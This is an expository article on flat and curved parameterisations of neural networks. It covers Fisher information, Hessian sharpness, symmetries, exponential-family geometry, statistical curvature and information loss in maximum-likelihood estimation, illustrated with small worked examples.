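# Flat and curved parameterisations of neural networks, and what they mean for optimisation and generalisation

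## What does it mean for a network's parameterisation to be flat or curved?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It combines an input with the weights through a series of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear steps to produce an output. To train the network, people choose a loss, which measures how badly its outputs match a set of examples, and look for weights that make the loss low. The usual method is gradient descent, which repeatedly computes how the loss changes with each weight and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it.

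A network's weights work like coordinates. Latitude and longitude label places on the ground, and a different grid could label the same places with different numbers. Likewise, a weight vector labels a function, or more exactly a probability distribution over answers. The parameterisation is the map from the weight vector to that distribution. Writers on neural networks use "flat" and "curved" to describe at least four things: the loss around a minimum, the coordinates, the family of distributions the network can produce, and the metric that measures distance within that family. A network can be perfectly flat in one sense and very curved in another, as a two-weight example shows.

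### From weights to distributions

*New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (Martens, 2014) describes prediction in two stages. A network with weights θ first computes an output f(x, θ) from an input x, and a simple fixed rule then turns that output into a probability distribution over possible answers y. In regression, the distribution is usually a bell curve with variance 1 centred on the output. In classification, the rule is the softmax, which converts a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

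The loss is then the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the observed answer, averaged over the data. For the bell curve, the loss on each observation is ½(y − f)² plus a constant, so minimising squared error also maximises the probability of the data.

The smallest network with more than one layer has one input x and two weights, a and b, and computes f = a·b·x. Suppose the true relation is y = x plus noise of variance 1, and the inputs have mean square 1. Averaged over unlimited data, the loss is ½(ab − 1)² plus a constant from the noise. Every pair with ab = 1 is therefore a minimum, including (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), and these pairs form a hyperbola in the plane of weights. The weights affect the predictions only through their product, the slope w = ab, so the model family, meaning all the distributions the network can produce, has only one real parameter.

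### Distance between distributions: the Fisher information matrix

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. It is the average log ratio of the first distribution's probability to the second's, taken over outcomes drawn from the first. For two bell curves of variance 1, it equals half the squared distance between their centres. In the example, the divergence between the models with slopes w and w′ is therefore ½(w − w′)², averaged over inputs.

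If the weights move by a small vector d, the KL divergence between the new distribution and the old one is, as Martens sets out,

KL = ½ dᵀF d + terms of third order and higher.

There is no first-order term because the divergence has its minimum, zero, at d = 0. The matrix F is the Fisher information matrix. It has one row and one column per weight, and each entry is the average product of the derivatives of log p(y | x, θ) with respect to the two corresponding weights. The average is over the inputs and over answers y that the model generates. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, show that the common shortcut of using the training labels instead gives a different matrix, which does not in general capture second-order information.

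For the two-weight network, the derivative of log p is (y − abx)·bx with respect to a and (y − abx)·ax with respect to b. When the model generates y, (y − abx)² averages 1, and x² averages 1 by assumption. The Fisher information matrix therefore has rows (b², ab) and (ab, a²). Its eigenvalues are a² + b², in the direction (b, a), and 0, in the direction (a, −b).

The zero eigenvalue means that a small move along (a, −b) leaves the distribution unchanged to this order, because the change in one weight offsets the change in the other. The other eigenvalue depends heavily on the weights. At (1, 1), raising b by 0.1 changes the slope from 1 to 1.1 and gives a KL divergence of 0.005. At (10, 0.1), the same change in b takes the slope from 1 to 2, and the divergence is 0.5, a hundred times as much. If the model is parameterised by its slope instead, the Fisher information is 1 everywhere.

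Some papers call the Fisher matrix F a "curvature matrix". Sun (2025), in *Deterministic Bounds and Random Estimates of Metric Tensors on Neuromanifolds*, objects that F is strictly a degenerate metric, a rule that turns small parameter changes into squared distances but gives some non-zero changes a length of zero. A metric can have curvature, but that is a separate quantity that depends on how F changes from point to point in parameter space. Statisticians call a model singular if its Fisher matrix loses rank somewhere in that space, and most neural networks are singular.

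### The curvature of the loss

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Its eigenvalues measure how sharply the loss bends upwards (or downwards, if they are negative) along a set of perpendicular directions. The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness. Around a flat minimum, the loss rises slowly as the weights move.

The chain rule splits the Hessian into two parts:

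Hessian = average of JᵀAJ + average of Σ r·(second derivatives of f).

J holds the first derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to the weights. A is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs, and r is the first derivative of the loss with respect to each output. For half the squared error, A is 1 and r is the residual f − y. The sum runs over the outputs. The first part, the Gauss-Newton matrix, has no negative curvature in any direction if the loss is convex in the outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy (the usual classification loss) are. The second part can have either sign.

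In the example, the second derivatives of abx with respect to a alone and b alone are 0, and the mixed derivative is x. The average of (abx − y)·x is ab − 1, so the second part has zeros on its diagonal and ab − 1 off it. Adding the Gauss-Newton part, whose rows are (b², ab) and (ab, a²), gives a Hessian with rows (b², 2ab − 1) and (2ab − 1, a²). At a = b = 0 the Gauss-Newton part is zero, so the Hessian equals the second part. Its eigenvalues are 1 and −1, so the origin is a saddle point.

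The second part disappears if the network's outputs are linear in its weights, because the second derivatives of f are then zero everywhere. *Unraveling the Hessian* (2024) points out that research on the neural tangent kernel assumes this linearity. The second part also disappears if the network fits the data exactly, because every r is then zero. If the fit is nearly exact, the second part is small. Kunstner and colleagues bound the gap between the Hessian and its Gauss-Newton part by the total size of the r terms times a constant that limits how quickly the network's gradients can change. A softmax classifier with finite weights can't fit the data exactly, because it never assigns a probability of exactly 1.

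The Gauss-Newton part is also the Fisher matrix for commonly used losses. The condition, stated by Kunstner and colleagues, is that the output distribution is an exponential family (one whose log-density is linear in suitable coordinates, called natural parameters, up to a normalising term) and the network outputs those natural parameters. Squared error and softmax cross-entropy both meet this condition. *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi, 2024) gives the reason for squared error. The Fisher matrix is the Hessian that would result if the model generated its own labels. The residuals would then average to zero for every input, so the second part of the Hessian would drop out.

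At any minimum of the two-weight loss, the Hessian therefore equals the Fisher matrix, and the sharpness is a² + b². That is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1), for the same function. Gan (2026), in *Product-Stability*, proves the general version for any loss l(ab): the sharpness at a minimum is the second derivative of l times a² + b², so the hyperbola contains minima as sharp as one likes. (Papers that leave out the factor ½ in the squared error, such as *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks* (2020), get numbers twice as large.)

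Researchers commonly drop the second part of the Hessian, which is often reasonable at the end of training. Dauphin and colleagues present evidence that it is a mistake earlier on. They trained image classifiers with a penalty on the size of the loss gradient, which brings the Hessian into every training step. On ImageNet, networks with the ReLU activation (which replaces negative numbers with zero) and networks with GELU, a smooth relative of it, both reached 76.8% accuracy without the penalty. As the penalty grew, GELU networks improved and ReLU networks got worse. The main difference between them lies in the second part of the Hessian, because ReLU has no usable second derivative. Adding an artificial second derivative to ReLU, or removing GELU's, changed how well the penalty worked. These results cover only one family of penalties in image classification, but they rule out the claim that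 the second part never matters.

### Bent coordinates and bent families

In regression, a network's predictions on n inputs can be treated as a point in n-dimensional space. As the weights vary, the point sweeps out a surface. Half the squared distance between two points on this surface is the KL divergence between the two models, summed over the inputs. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Least Squares* (Transtrum, Machta and Sethna, 2010) uses this picture to separate three kinds of curvature, all of which come from the second derivatives of f.

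Parameter-effects curvature comes from the choice of coordinates. Their illustration starts with a flat plane and an even grid of parameters, then replaces each parameter with its square. The grid lines bunch up in some places and spread out in others, but the plane stays flat. Parameter-effects curvature is the part of the second derivatives that points along the surface.

The statisticians Bates and Watts define intrinsic curvature using the part of a model's second derivative that is perpendicular to the surface of its possible outputs. It measures how the surface itself bends inside the larger space, and no choice of coordinates removes it. For example, the sum of two decaying exponentials with unknown rates, a standard curve-fitting model, has intrinsic curvature.

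The Riemann curvature of the Fisher metric is another kind of curvature, which can be detected by measuring distances within the surface, without reference to the space around it. Rolling a sheet of paper into a cylinder bends it in three dimensions but leaves every distance along the paper unchanged, so its Riemann curvature is zero. The surface for a single exponential with an unknown rate and height also bends but has zero Riemann curvature. Bates and Watts call this bending within the larger space "intrinsic" curvature, whereas Transtrum and colleagues call it "extrinsic" and reserve "intrinsic" for Riemann curvature.

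The word "flat" can also mislead. Nielsen (2018), in *An elementary introduction to information geometry*, stresses that a metric and a connection (a rule for what counts as moving in a straight line) are independent structures, and that curvature comes from the connection. Information geometry calls exponential families flat because of a particular connection, even when the Riemann curvature of their Fisher metric is not zero.

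In the two-weight example, the predictions are ab times the list of inputs, x, so they always lie on a straight line through the origin. The mixed second derivative is x, which points along that line, so all the non-linearity comes from the choice of coordinates. For positive weights, replacing a and b with w = ab and the ratio a/b removes it, because the predictions are linear in w and do not depend on the ratio.

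| What may be flat or curved | What measures it | In the two-weight example |
|---|---|---|
| Loss around a minimum | Hessian; sharpness is its largest eigenvalue | a² + b², so 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1) |
| Coordinates | Parameter-effects curvature | Curved in (a, b), flat in the slope w |
| Model family | Intrinsic curvature (Bates and Watts) | Zero: the predictions lie on a straight line |
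| Fisher metric | Its Riemann curvature | Zero, as for any one-dimensional family |

At a minimum of squared error, the residuals are perpendicular to the surface of predictions, so only the component of the second derivatives that points off the surface can contribute to the second part of the Hessian. This is why that part vanishes along the whole hyperbola, even though noise keeps the individual residuals away from zero. It may not vanish for a family with intrinsic curvature.

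### Reparameterisation and symmetry

There are two ways to change a network's weights without changing the function it computes, and people often confuse them. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) distinguishes the two. A reparameterisation is a change of coordinates, in which a smooth invertible map takes one parameter space to another and the loss is rewritten in the new coordinates. A symmetry maps the weights to a different point in the same parameter space, where the network computes the same function.

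In the example, the move from (a, b) to (10a, b/10) is a symmetry. It takes (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) and raises the sharpness from 2 to 100.01. For positive weights, switching to the logarithms α = log a and β = log b is a reparameterisation. The loss becomes ½(exp(α + β) − 1)² plus the constant, and at every minimum all four entries of its Hessian equal 1, so the sharpness is 2. The weights (10, 0.1) and the function they compute are unchanged, but the sharpness there falls from 100.01 to 2.

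Kristiadi and colleagues address the coordinate problem by writing down the metric on the weights explicitly and transforming it along with the Hessian. The eigenvalues of the inverse metric times the Hessian are then the same in any coordinates, but someone still has to choose the metric. *Flatness After All?* (2025) similarly argues that "sharp" and "flat" are geometric words, which have no meaning in a parameter space without an inner product. Transforming the metric does not resolve the symmetry problem, which Kristiadi and colleagues leave to others. With the ordinary Euclidean metric on (a, b), for example, the sharpness values remain 2 and 100.01 under any change of coordinates.

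Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, list many symmetries of real networks, such as swapping two hidden units together with their connections, adding the same vector to every row of weights that feeds a softmax, or multiplying the query weights of an attention layer by an invertible matrix and undoing the change in the key weights. ReLU layers allow the same kind of rescaling as the two-weight network. Dong and Cheng (2026), in *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks*, conclude that curvature should be a property of the whole class of weight vectors that give the same function, not of any one of them.

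Symmetry also does not account for every flat direction. The curve of equivalent weights through (1, 1) is a hyperbola, and a straight step along its tangent, to (1 + t, 1 − t), gives a slope of 1 − t² and an excess loss of ½t⁴. The Hessian has zero curvature in this direction, but the loss still rises. Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026), in *Flat oceans*, looked for straight directions along which a trained network's outputs stay constant, exactly or nearly, on a given dataset, which is a weaker condition than staying constant on every possible input. They found large regions of this kind in networks trained on handwritten digits. In one ReLU network with layers of 64 units, the median distance one could move in these directions was about 300 times that for generic directions. Many of these directions exist because some units are inactive on part of the data, so moving along them would change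 the network's outputs on other inputs.

### Why the distinctions matter

The Fisher matrix determines how precisely a parameter can be estimated from data. With n observations, the usual large-sample variance of the estimated slope in the example is about 1/n. The separate estimates of a and b have no such variance because the matrix has no inverse, and (1, 1) cannot be distinguished from (10, 0.1) with any amount of data. In the curve-fitting problems that Transtrum and colleagues studied, the curvature from bent coordinates, called parameter-effects curvature, was typically the largest of the three kinds, and it slowed the fitting algorithms.

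Training depends on the Hessian in the coordinates that the optimiser uses. In the classical analysis, as Gan summarises it, gradient descent is guaranteed to converge only if the learning rate (step size) is below 2 divided by the sharpness. That limit is 1 at the minimum (1, 1) and about 0.02 at (10, 0.1). In practice, networks often train at or slightly beyond the limit.

The most heated argument has been about generalisation, meaning performance on new data. Many researchers have held that flat minima generalise better, and Gan cites several studies that report a correlation. But the weight vectors (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give identical predictions on every input, so they have identical test error. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) calls such weight vectors "observationally equivalent". *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) responds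 by adjusting the Hessian for the size of the weights before measuring anything. The example shows that raw sharpness cannot determine test error, but it leaves open whether the two are correlated among the minima that training reaches, since gradient descent does not pick points on the hyperbola at random.

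## Which families of distributions are flat, and where do networks fall?

The two-weight network's predictions all lie on one straight line, so its family of distributions is flat even though its coordinates are curved. Most networks produce curved families. Measuring that curvature requires a definition of "straight" for sets of probability distributions, and statisticians base theirs on exponential families.

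### Exponential families and their two sets of coordinates

An exponential family gives an outcome y the probability (or density)

p(y | θ) = g(y) · exp(θ·t(y) − ψ(θ)).

Here t(y) is a list of numbers computed from the outcome, g(y) is a fixed starting density, and ψ(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The vector θ holds the natural parameters, one for each number in t(y). The log-density is linear in θ except for ψ(θ), which does not depend on y.

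The normal, Poisson, binomial and gamma distributions all fit this form. Efron notes in *Exponential Families in Theory and Practice* that the natural parameter often isn't the familiar one. For a coin that lands heads with probability π, it is the log-odds, log(π/(1 − π)), and for a Poisson count, it is the logarithm of the mean.

The expectation parameters η are the average values of t(y). For the coin this is π, and for the Poisson count it is the mean. Each value of θ corresponds to one value of η, so either can parameterise the family. The Fisher information matrix in natural parameters is the second derivative of ψ, and its inverse is the Fisher matrix in expectation parameters. For the coin, the two matrices are π(1 − π) and 1/(π(1 − π)).

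Liu and Ihler (2014) prove in *Distributed Estimation, Information Loss and Exponential Families* that if several computers each fit an exponential family to an equal share of the data, averaging their expectation parameters gives exactly the fit to all the data. For a Gaussian with mean zero, this means averaging the variances, because averaging the standard deviations gives a different answer.

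### Two kinds of straight line

When the mean μ and variance σ² of a normal distribution N(μ, σ²) are both unknown, t(y) is the pair (y, y²). The natural parameters are then μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²), and the expectation parameters are μ and μ² + σ².

A straight path from N(0, 1) to N(4, 1) passes through different distributions in natural and expectation parameters. In natural parameters, the end points are (0, −½) and (4, −½), so the halfway point is (2, −½), which is N(2, 1). In expectation parameters, the end points are (0, 1) and (4, 17), so the halfway point is (2, 9), which is N(2, 5).

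The same happens with a softmax classifier's probabilities over K classes. A straight path in natural parameters interpolates the log-probabilities and then rescales the resulting probabilities to add up to 1, while a straight path in expectation parameters interpolates the probabilities themselves.

A connection is flat if all its straight paths, or geodesics, are ordinary straight lines in some coordinate system. An exponential family has two flat connections, one from its natural parameters and one from its expectation parameters, which *How Inefficient Is Natural Gradient Descent?* (2026) describes as two different straight-line geometries. The family is called dually flat because the Fisher metric links the two connections. If one vector moves along a path by one connection and a second vector moves along it by the other, their inner product under that metric stays the same, although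 neither connection alone preserves lengths and angles.

Nielsen sets out a version of Pythagoras's theorem for KL divergence that follows from dual flatness. If the path from P to Q is straight in expectation parameters, the path from Q to R is straight in natural parameters, and the two meet at a right angle under the Fisher metric, then the divergence from P to R is the sum of the divergences from P to Q and from Q to R. For P = N(4, 5), Q = N(4, 1) and R = N(0, 1), the divergence from P to R is 1.20 + 8 = 9.20. *Differential Geometry of Curved Exponential Families* (Amari, 1982) shows that maximum likelihood has a similar geometry. It picks the model closest in KL divergence to a point that represents the data, and the path from that point to the model is straight in expectation parameters and perpendicular to the family.

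### The Fisher metric is usually not flat

The Fisher metric also has its own straight lines, which are the shortest paths between distributions. For the normal family, the squared length of a small step is (dμ² + 2dσ²)/σ², so a change in the mean adds less length when the distribution is wide. Between N(0, 1) and N(4, 1), the path that keeps the variance at 1 has length 4. The shortest path has length 3.24, and along it the distribution widens to N(2, 3) at the midpoint.

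Amari calculates that this metric has constant Riemann curvature −1/2. The curvature is negative, so the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees, as on a saddle. The normal family is still dually flat.

Distributions over K outcomes curve the other way. The square roots of the K probabilities have squares that add up to 1, so they form a point on a sphere of radius 1. Amir and Ghosh (2026), in *On Higher-Order Geometric Refinements of Classical Covariance Asymptotics*, use this map for general families and show that the Fisher metric is four times the ordinary inner product there. Lengths are twice as large, which makes it a sphere of radius 2 with curvature 1/4. With three outcomes, the family is one eighth of the sphere's surface, a triangle with three right angles. (With two outcomes it is only an arc, which has no Riemann curvature.)

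| Kind of straight path | Halfway from N(0, 1) to N(4, 1) | Halfway from (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | Curvature of the normal family | Curvature for three or more outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural parameters | N(2, 1) | (0.425, 0.425, 0.150) | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest path under the Fisher metric | N(2, 3) | (0.440, 0.440, 0.120) | −1/2 | 1/4 |
| Expectation parameters | N(2, 5) | (0.450, 0.450, 0.100) | 0 | 0 |

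Amari cites a theorem of Chentsov that supports these choices for distributions over finitely many outcomes. If the geometry must stay the same under changes to the outcomes that preserve the statistical information, then the Fisher metric is the only possible metric, up to a constant factor, and the only possible connections form a family with a single index, α. Natural parameters correspond to α = 1, expectation parameters to α = −1, and the Fisher metric's shortest paths to α = 0. In any exponential family the curvature is proportional to 1 − α², so it is zero at α = ±1 but usually not in between.

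All three agree when only the mean of a normal distribution varies. Efron (1978) notes in *The Geometry of Exponential Families* that the natural and expectation parameters then coincide and the geometry is Euclidean. Regression with a known noise level is an example, which is why the earlier picture of predictions as points in flat space works.

### Statistical curvature

Efron (1975), in *Defining the Curvature of a Statistical Problem*, regards one-parameter exponential families as straight lines through the space of all distributions, and asks how far any other family departs from one. Let l′ and l″ be the first and second derivatives of log p(y | θ) with respect to the parameter. Both vary with the outcome y. The squared statistical curvature is

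γ² = [Var(l″) − Cov(l′, l″)²/Var(l′)] / Var(l′)².

The variance of l′ is the Fisher information. The bracket is the residual variance of l″ after linear regression on l′. Dividing by the squared information makes the result independent of the parameter's units.

In an exponential family with its natural parameter, l″ is the same for every outcome, so γ² is zero. In other coordinates l″ can vary, but l′ predicts it exactly, so γ² is still zero. For example, suppose the two weights of the earlier network are equal, so that the slope is w², and take the input x = 1. Then l′ = 2w(y − w²) and l″ = 2(y − w²) − 4w². For any non-zero w, l″ equals l′/w − 4w², so regressing l″ on l′ leaves no residual.

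Sei (2018), in *Efron's curvature of the structural gradient model*, states the general result that statistical curvature does not depend on the parameterisation and is zero throughout a family only if the family is exponential. Zero curvature is a stricter condition than dual flatness. Nielsen shows that mixtures of fixed distributions in varying proportions are also dually flat, but their statistical curvature need not be zero. One of Sei's examples, the density 1 + 2θ cos(πx₁) cos(πx₂) on a square, has a squared curvature of 1.25 at θ = 0.

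A family can also be curved even when it lies inside an exponential family. Amari considers a measurement whose error grows in proportion to the quantity measured, so that its mean is u and its standard deviation is a·u. Every member is a normal distribution, but the members trace out a parabola in the natural parameters. The squared curvature is 2a⁴/(1 + 2a²)³, which is at most about 0.074.

Repeated observations reduce the curvature, so γ² falls to γ²/n with n independent draws. *A geometrical perspective on parametric psychometric models* (2024) gives a rule of thumb that the harmful effects of curvature, such as the loss of information when an estimate replaces the full data, should become negligible once n exceeds 8γ².

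### Where neural networks fall

A softmax output layer is an exponential family in its own weights if the hidden features are fixed. Let h be the vector of features for an input and w_k the row of output weights for class k. The log-probability of the label y is then

w_y·h − log Σ exp(w_k·h),

where the sum runs over the classes. The first term is linear in the weights, and the second is the normalising term. Adding up over a dataset keeps the same form. The cross-entropy loss is therefore convex in these weights, and its Hessian equals the Fisher matrix everywhere, not just at a minimum.

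If the output weights are fixed and the features vary, the final hidden vector becomes the natural parameter. In a language model, which outputs probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word), the Fisher matrix for this vector is the covariance of the rows of output weights. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, carried this matrix back to earlier layers. He then made small changes to the internal activations of 11 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and compared the resulting KL divergence with the Fisher matrix's prediction. Over 99 measurements, the median ratio of the two was 1.000, and the range was 0.948 to 1.224. The Fisher metric therefore predicts the effect of small activation changes on the output well in models of that size. Because the test changed activations rather than weights, it does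 not show how much the family curves as the weights vary.

The scores that go into the softmax are its natural parameters. They are usually non-linear functions of the hidden weights, so they trace out a curved surface as those weights vary. Statisticians call the resulting set of distributions a curved exponential family. As Liu and Ihler explain, it reduces to a smaller exponential family if the natural parameters are linear in the model's parameters, and statistical curvature measures the departure from linearity.

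The standard theory also assumes that the Fisher matrix has an inverse, which fails for most networks. A one-weight network avoids this complication.

### A network with one weight

A network that computes tanh(wx), where tanh is a smooth function that rises from −1 to 1, makes the predictions (tanh w, tanh 2w) on the inputs 1 and 2. As w varies, this point moves along a curve. Near w = 0 the curve follows the straight line through the origin and (1, 2), because tanh is almost linear there. As w grows, the second prediction levels off before the first, and the curve turns towards (1, 1).

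For normal noise with variance 1, Liu and Ihler show that statistical curvature equals the ordinary curvature of this curve, that is, 1 divided by the radius of the circle that fits it best. At w = 0.5:

- The predictions are (0.462, 0.762).
- The first derivatives are (0.786, 0.840), so the Fisher information, their squared length, is 1.324.
- The second derivatives are (−0.727, −2.559).
- The part of the second derivative perpendicular to the curve has length 1.218, and dividing by 1.324 gives a curvature of about 0.92.

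The squared statistical curvature is therefore about 0.85, so by the rule of thumb at least seven observations are needed at each input. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the squared curvature is multiplied by σ². With σ = 0.1 it is about 0.0085, and one observation at each input is enough. The curve has the same shape in both cases, but with less noise the estimate varies over a shorter stretch of it, which is closer to straight.

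The curvature also depends on the weight. It is zero at w = 0, rises to about 1.6 near w = 0.93, and approaches 1 as w goes to infinity.

Statistical curvature also depends on the type of label. If the same network outputs log-odds for yes-or-no answers, the natural parameters trace the same curve, but one answer carries less information than one measurement with noise of variance 1. At w = 0.5 the squared statistical curvature is about 3.75, more than four times the value for regression.

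### Splitting the curvature in two

In the tanh example, 0.92 is also the intrinsic curvature of Bates and Watts, because it comes from the part of the second derivative perpendicular to the curve. The part along the curve has length 2.365, and dividing this by 1.324 gives a parameter-effects curvature of 1.79, about twice as large.

Changing coordinates alters only the parameter-effects curvature. With u = tanh w as the parameter, the curve is (u, 2u/(1 + u²)). At the same point, the parameter-effects curvature falls to 0.98 and the intrinsic curvature is still 0.92. Using distance along the curve as the parameter would remove the parameter-effects curvature.

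R Documentation's *rms.curv* describes an R function that calculates both curvatures for a fitted regression, averaged over directions. It mentions a suggested threshold of 0.3, above which a flat plane approximates the surface poorly.

Intrinsic curvature depends on the inputs as well as on the network. With only the input x = 1, the tanh network can predict any number between −1 and 1. That is a segment of a straight line, so the intrinsic curvature is zero. Transtrum and colleagues point out that a model with as many parameters as data points is always flat in this sense, since its surface fills the space of possible predictions. A large network can therefore have no intrinsic curvature on a small training set and still be curved on a larger set of inputs. (Very wide networks can also come close to being linear in their weights, which reduces both kinds of curvature.)

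### The shape of fitted models

Transtrum and colleagues call the surface of predictions the model manifold, and they measured its shape for several models with many parameters. From a point near the middle, they followed the straightest paths in different directions until they reached an edge. Edges usually occur where parameters approach extreme values. The tanh network has two edges, at (−1, −1) and (1, 1), and its infinite range of weights produces a curve only about 3.0 long.

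The widths of the model manifold shrank by a roughly constant factor from one direction to the next. In an eight-parameter model built from decaying exponentials, they spanned about four orders of magnitude. Transtrum and colleagues call this shape a hyper-ribbon, which is long in one direction, narrower in the next, and extremely thin in the last. They explain it by interpolation. Fixing a smooth function's values at a few points leaves it little freedom in between, and each further fixed point leaves less.

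The Fisher matrix of such a model has eigenvalues spread over many orders of magnitude, but this spread could be an accident of the coordinates. A change of parameters can turn the matrix at any one point into any other positive definite matrix, including one with equal eigenvalues. The widths avoid this problem because they are distances between predictions, which don't depend on the choice of parameters. In the exponential model, they also closely matched the square roots of the eigenvalues, so the original parameters described the overall shape surprisingly well.

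The surfaces were also much flatter than the non-linearity of the models would suggest. In their analysis, parameter-effects curvature exceeds the curvature of the surface itself (intrinsic curvature) by a factor of roughly the ratio of the surface's largest width to its smallest. In one model made of exponentials, the factor was about 100,000. Bates and Watts had likewise found that intrinsic curvature was smaller than parameter-effects curvature in all 24 published datasets they examined.

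Transtrum and colleagues repeated the measurements on a neural network with four inputs, four hidden tanh units and two outputs. Its widths followed the same pattern, and its parameter-effects curvature was again much larger than its intrinsic curvature. This suggests that most of the non-linearity in such a network comes from its coordinates, as in the two-weight example. But the network was kept tiny to make the computation easy, and the interpolation argument assumes that the outputs vary smoothly between data points. In a larger model of signalling in rat cells, the measured widths were several orders of magnitude smaller than predicted from the eigenvalues, probably because the starting point lay near a corner of the surface.

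## What does curvature cost an estimator?

An estimator is a rule that turns data into a guess at a parameter. Maximum likelihood, the rule behind most network training, picks the parameter value that gives the observed data the highest probability. A curved family of distributions makes this estimate lose some of the information in the data, and curved coordinates add bias and variance. As the sample grows, the lost information shrinks relative to the total information, and the added bias and variance shrink relative to the total error.

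### The best possible variance

The score is the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to the parameter, and its variance for one observation is the Fisher information, i. The Cramér-Rao bound applies to unbiased estimators, whose average over repeated samples equals the true value. With n independent observations,

variance ≥ 1/(n·i).

If an estimator has mean θ for every value of θ, differentiating that equation with respect to θ shows that the estimator's covariance with the score of the whole sample is 1. The square of a covariance cannot exceed the product of the two variances, and the variance of the sample's score is n·i, so the estimator's variance is at least 1/(n·i). With several parameters, i becomes the Fisher information matrix and its inverse replaces 1/i.

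Some estimators reach the bound exactly, such as the sample average for a normal distribution with variance 1 and unknown mean, which has variance 1/n. More generally, Amari notes that the sample average of t(y) in an exponential family is an unbiased estimate of the expectation parameters and attains the bound. Most estimators only approach it. Statisticians call an estimator first-order efficient if n times its variance tends to 1/i as n grows.

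This criterion does not distinguish between good estimators. Rao points out in *Asymptotic Efficiency and Limiting Information* that maximum likelihood and several other estimators all meet it. One of these is minimum chi-square, which chooses the parameter that minimises the sum of the squared gaps between observed and predicted proportions, each divided by the predicted proportion.

Large-sample variance can also be a misleading measure of an estimator. Rao gives an example for the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1. The estimator is the sample average, unless that average is within n^(−1/4) of zero, in which case it is a small constant α times the sample median. If the true mean is not 0, this estimator does as well as the average in large samples. If the true mean is 0, n times its variance tends to α²π/2, which can be far below the supposed minimum of 1, even though the estimator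 then relies on the median, which uses the data less well than the average. Rao therefore prefers to judge an estimator by how closely it can reproduce the score.

### Information lost in a curved family

In an exponential family, the maximum-likelihood estimate determines the average of t(y), which contains all the sample's information about the parameter. For example, two sequences of coin tosses with the same length and number of heads give the same estimate and support it equally strongly. In a curved family, two datasets of the same size can give the same estimate but support it to different degrees, so the estimate alone does not contain all the information about the parameter.

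The information loss is the Fisher information in the whole sample, n·i, minus the information in the estimate. For a one-parameter family, Efron related the limit of this loss to the statistical curvature γ, which measures how far the family departs from an exponential one. As n grows, the loss approaches γ²·i, the information in γ² observations.

Fisher devised a model that shows what information the maximum-likelihood estimate loses. Each observation is a point in the plane with normal noise of variance 1 in both directions. Its mean lies on a circle of known radius ρ, at an unknown angle. The Fisher information is ρ² and the statistical curvature is 1/ρ. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the angle of the average observation, so it ignores the average's distance from the centre.

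The score of the whole sample, evaluated at the true angle, is n·ρ times this distance times the sine of the error in the estimated angle. Once the estimate is fixed, only the distance can still vary. The lost information is the variance that remains in the score, averaged over estimates:

- The distance has variance of about 1/n.
- The squared sine averages about 1/(nρ²), the variance of the estimated angle.
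- The loss is therefore about n²ρ² · 1/(nρ²) · 1/n = 1.

The loss is one unit of information, whatever the sample size. Since one observation carries ρ² units, this equals the information in 1/ρ² observations. For ρ = 0.5 that is four observations, and for ρ = 10 it is a hundredth of one, because a circle of that radius is nearly straight over the range of the noise.

When ρ = 0.5, the rule of thumb that n should exceed 8γ² requires more than 32 observations. With 32, the estimate loses about an eighth of the information. With four, the formula for this loss implies that all the information is lost, which cannot be right, because the average of four points still gives some indication of the angle. The formula holds in the limit of large n and is unreliable in samples that small.

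Other first-order efficient estimators can lose more. Rao proved that maximum likelihood loses the least, by his measure, for data that fall into a finite number of categories, among estimators that solve a smooth equation in the observed proportions. Compared with maximum likelihood, if minimum chi-square loses k more observations, then minimising the Hellinger distance, which compares square roots of probabilities, loses k/4 more, and a version of chi-square that divides by the observed proportions loses 4k more. Statisticians call an estimator with the smallest possible loss second-order efficient. Eguchi (1983), in *Second Order Efficiency of Minimum Contrast Estimators in a Curved Exponential Family*, proved that a class of other estimators is also second-order efficient.

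### The same estimate with different precision

On the circle, the estimate doesn't depend on the average's distance from the centre, but that distance shows how much to trust the estimate. Let R be the distance divided by ρ. The observed information, which is minus the second derivative of the log-likelihood at the estimate, is nρ²R. The expected information, given by the Fisher matrix, is nρ².

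Suppose ρ = 0.5 and n = 32. The expected information gives a standard error of 20 degrees for the angle. The observed information gives 29 degrees if the average lies 0.25 from the centre and 17 degrees if it lies 0.75 away. Such differences are common. According to Efron, R is approximately normal around 1 with standard deviation γ/√n, which is 0.35 here, so about a third of samples have an R below 0.65 or above 1.35.

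Fisher argued for using the observed information, and Efron and Hinkley later supported him. They warned that standard errors based on the observed and expected information can differ substantially once γ²/n reaches 1/8, which matches the rule of thumb. Keeping the distance along with the angle recovers all the lost information, because together they determine the average. Amari proves a general version, in which adding a set of statistics built from the family's curvature reduces the loss to zero as n grows.

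For a network, the observed information divided by n is the Hessian of the training loss at the minimum, so the gap between observed and expected information is n times the second part of the Hessian.

If the average is at the centre, every angle fits equally well and the observed information is zero. If the average moves past the centre, the angle that used to fit best still makes the score zero, but now gives the worst fit. Every curved one-parameter family inside an exponential family has such a critical point, at a distance of 1/γ from the fitted distribution.

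Efron (2018), in *Curvature and inference for maximum likelihood estimates*, extended this to several parameters. He identified a "region of stability" among the datasets that make the score zero at a given estimate. The estimate's accuracy depends on where the data lie within this region, and outside it the estimate is not even a local maximum of the likelihood.

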